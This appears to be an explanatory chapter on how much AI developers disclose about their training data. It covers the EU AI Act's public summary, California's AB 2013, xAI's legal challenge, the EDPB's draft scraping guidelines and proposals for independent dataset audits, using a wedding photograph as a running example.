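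Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average total score of 41, down from 58 in 2024, but changes in the test may account for much of that fall. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public information and could have missed some disclosures. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) was still citing this edition at the end of October 2026.

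A company can also release a model without releasing anything about its data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models, yet all three ranked in the bottom half of the Index.

### The European Union's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained it on. The requirement also covers open-source models. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries.

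The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives companies a six-page form to complete and sets different levels of detail for different kinds of data, partly to protect trade secrets.

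| Kind of data | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each one |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Limited information |
| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
| Scraped data | Crawlers and how they behave, collection period, kinds of content, and the largest domains |
| Data from the company's users | Minimal information |
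| Machine-generated data | The models that produced it |

For each type of data, such as text or images, the company reports the total size as one of three very broad ranges. It does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

The company must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company must name the top 5% or the top 1,000. A large company that scraped a million domains would name 100,000 and omit 900,000. The named domains would probably still account for most of the content, because web pictures are concentrated on a few sites. In CommonPool, 50 domains supplied about 45% of the English pairs that Lee and colleagues studied. The omitted domains would include most family blogs and small firms' websites.

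Earlier proposals would have revealed more about images. Open Future (2024), a think tank, wanted companies to list the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data, with each domain's weight, and to disclose the criteria their crawlers used to choose links. In January 2025 the AI Office (2025) proposed separate lists of the top 10% for types such as text and images. On the final form, a company gives a single list that represents the different types of data. A photographer who finds her website on that list may not be able to tell whether the company took her pictures or only her text.

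If a website is not listed, the Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell the people concerned, on request, whether they scraped it.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. It has no exemption for small companies. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics the summary has to cover:

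1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary
4. the types of data
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they contain personal information
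8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through California's unfair competition law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund for enforcement.

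### The wedding photograph under both laws

Suppose a company trained an image generator on the wedding photograph from the earlier examples, and the photographer and the guest read both of the company's summaries.

| Vetting question | EU summary | California summary | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Large public datasets and most-scraped domains | Sources or owners of datasets | The page the photograph came from |
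| Consent | How the company handled opt-outs from data mining | Whether it bought or licensed datasets | Whether the photographer or the guest agreed |
| Privacy | General descriptions of scraped data and user data | Whether datasets contain personal information | Whether the guest's face or name is in the data |
| Potential for harm | How the company removed illegal content | Whether and why it cleaned the data | What the filters missed |

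The photographer's own website is probably too small for the European list. If the company ranked domains by where the image files were stored, the list might instead include the storage provider, whose name would not identify her. The Californian summary would almost certainly state that the data contains personal information, as any large web crawl does, but the guest would learn nothing about the photograph from that.

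Both laws are more useful when companies disclose whole datasets. If a company names LAION-5B as a source, readers can search the dataset's public index and apply the findings of years of audits to the company's model. A disclosure is much less useful when it refers to a private dataset.

Neither law requires a company to report how often its filters fail. A company can say that it removed illegal images and blurred faces without publishing any error rates, although it could estimate how many faces it missed by checking a small random sample. Both laws also apply only to those who offer models or AI systems, so a curator who only publishes a dataset does not have to write a summary.

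### Five European summaries and two brief Californian ones

Compliance in Europe began slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many of these providers had updated their models since the form appeared. Companies risked little by waiting, because enforcement was still almost seven months away.

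The three researchers wrote 242 criteria for judging the summaries, 46 of them on scraped data. The criteria cover whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and whether people can find and understand it. An outsider can judge most of these from the document alone, but would need the company's records to check whether a list of domains is correct.

The Swiss National AI Institute, one of the more open developers, has since completed the form for Apertus 1.5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) dates from 17 July, two weeks before enforcement began. The Apertus team's separate inventory includes much of the detail that the form does not require, so a sceptical reader can download the same sources and examine them.

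OpenAI's California disclosure covers its systems together and groups their data into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to about 2018. Orr objects that copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. According to Popular AI, xAI's disclosure also lists only broad categories.

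Apertus's developers used mostly public datasets and excluded material limited to non-commercial use, so they had less reason to fear publishing a detailed list of their data. Companies whose data raises the most questions also have the strongest legal reasons to disclose little about it.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation. It also considers the law too vague. In its appeal, it adds that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

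In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, which American governments may regulate more freely than other speech. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that in July California's attorney general called them "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between products.

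The federal appeals court for the western states heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still publish their summaries. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, because the lower court has not yet decided the constitutional claims.

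Outside groups have supported the law. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work. A brief described by the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) notes that xAI has already published a summary without apparent harm to its business. This is good evidence that a vague summary is harmless, but it doesn't show that a detailed one would be. The brief also lists preventing the sexual exploitation of children among California's interests, since investigators have found abuse images in training datasets. But none of the twelve topics covers such images, so a developer could address them all without saying whether it had searched for any.

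### Trade secrets and lists of billions of items

A company's choice of data can be commercially valuable. DataComp's curators improved their model's accuracy by several points just by choosing which image-text pairs to keep, and a rival could copy such a method for free if it were described in detail. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The case for secrecy is strongest for filtering methods and the proportions in which data sources are mixed. It is weaker for the names of websites, since anyone can crawl the same public pages, though xAI is right that knowing which sites proved useful would save a competitor some work.

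It is hard to argue that listing scraped items is infeasible, since CommonPool's curators, mostly academics, published a row for each of its 12.8 billion image-text pairs. A company that saves each image's address when crawling could produce a similar table at little cost. This would be harder for a company that discarded the addresses, as Amazon seems to have done with some of the files it reported.

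The better argument against publishing a complete index of a company's pictures is that it would expose the people in the data, as LAION-5B's index did. The people disclosure is meant to protect would therefore have good reason to oppose it.

### The choices that a summary leaves out

Orr argues that longer lists of contents would not make companies accountable either. A reader who knows what is in a dataset still doesn't know why it is there or how to contest it. Companies say little about how their crawlers find new pages or which pages they visit first, and these choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Curators make many decisions by trial and error and later describe them as an orderly plan. Orr uses legal scholar Evelyn Douek's term "transparency theater" for disclosures that satisfy a rule without making anyone accountable.

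LAION lowered its CLIP threshold between two datasets. A summary could list every source of both datasets without mentioning the threshold. Even with both thresholds published, Birhane and colleagues could only guess why LAION had changed it.

Orr's criticism applies less fully to AB 2013 than he suggests, since the law's ninth topic covers the purpose of any data cleaning. But a company's stated reasons are as hard to check as its lists. CommonPool's curators published the image-text pairs from before a CLIP filter was applied, which let researchers discover that the filter drops most non-English captions. No explanation from the curators could have replaced that comparison, and they may not have known about the effect themselves. Outsiders need the reasons to dispute a decision, but they also need the data to find out its effects.

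### The European guidelines on scraping

European privacy regulators want companies to make more of these decisions before they collect any data. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines for consultation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) interpret the GDPR for private organisations that scrape personal data to train generative AI models, or reuse a dataset that someone else has scraped.

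The EDPB recommends several steps under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. A developer should first consider whether synthetic data would serve the purpose. If not, it should define precise criteria for what to collect, such as pages in a particular language, and make an inventory of the data. It should filter out certain categories of data and exclude websites that typically contain them, along with sites that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, the developer can use software to remove details with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers, and anonymise some of the rest. To keep the data accurate, the EDPB also recommends using reliable sources and timestamping the data.

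CommonPool's method fits these recommendations badly. Its curators took every image with alt-text from eight years of web archives and filtered them afterwards. The draft covers developers who reuse their table today, but those developers would struggle to exclude websites that oppose scraping, because the table has no page addresses.

Companies that hold people's data must normally tell them. Under the draft, a developer might not have to inform each person individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Users of CommonPool could easily claim this exception because nobody could contact everyone in its pictures, but a company that photographs 2,000 volunteers could not claim it. The rule is realistic, but it could excuse developers from giving individual notice in the cases where people are least likely to find out otherwise.

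The EDPB suggests that a European court ruling may help developers who accidentally collect small amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, provided they take measures to prevent its collection and spread. Each developer would have to analyse whether the ruling applies to its case.

EPIC, an American privacy group, told the EDPB on 30 October 2026 that the draft does not go far enough. It wants the draft to state more firmly when companies cannot legally scrape for AI training, which EPIC says is "nearly always". It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape without intending to train models themselves. These brokers would not have to follow the advice on setting criteria and assessing risks before collection, when a curator can still save a page address or leave a website out.

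EPIC's point about brokers is strong, and it seems to apply equally to a group that publishes a free image-text dataset but trains no models. Its broader claim is harder to judge. The EDPB accepts that a developer can sometimes rely on legitimate interests. A regulator who agreed with EPIC would rule out nearly every dataset like those LAION and DataComp built.

### Confidential access and publicly funded audits

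A company could let auditors search its dataset on the company's computers without letting them take copies. This would protect trade secrets and the people in the pictures better than a public index would. Auditors could measure things that no summary contains, such as how many faces the blurring software missed. At least 11 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index did not earn the point for giving a third party direct access to their data.

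Giving auditors lawful access to suspected abuse images might help them catch errors like the one in Amazon's reports. For months, newspapers and child-protection staff relied on totals from those reports that were about 250 times too high. An auditor who could view the files would have needed to check only a few hundred, chosen at random, to discover that nearly all were false alarms.

In a confidential audit, the company can choose a friendly auditor or show only part of the data. The public would have more reason to trust the result if auditors drew their own random samples and could publish error rates without the company's approval. European enforcement does not currently provide for this. The AI Office can check whether a company has completed its summary correctly, but the European Commission has ruled out checking whether particular works were used.

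Public funding would also help with open datasets, which anyone may inspect but few can afford to. FHIBE's 10,318 photographs cost about $758,000, not counting staff time. At two cents per pair, the same sum would pay for inspecting twelve samples of three million pairs each, with some left over for follow-up research. Inspecting every pair in CommonPool once would cost $256 million. Public money would also make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. If auditors had confidential access but no independent funding, the companies would be paying for their own inspections.

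Neither arrangement would let the wedding guest find out whether her photograph is in a particular dataset. An auditor would have to answer individual requests to make that possible. The guest could submit a copy of the picture, and the auditor could compare its perceptual hash with those of the company's images, which would also find copies that a website had resized. If she had no copy, the auditor would need to search by her face, so she would have to provide biometric data to find out whether the company had her photograph.
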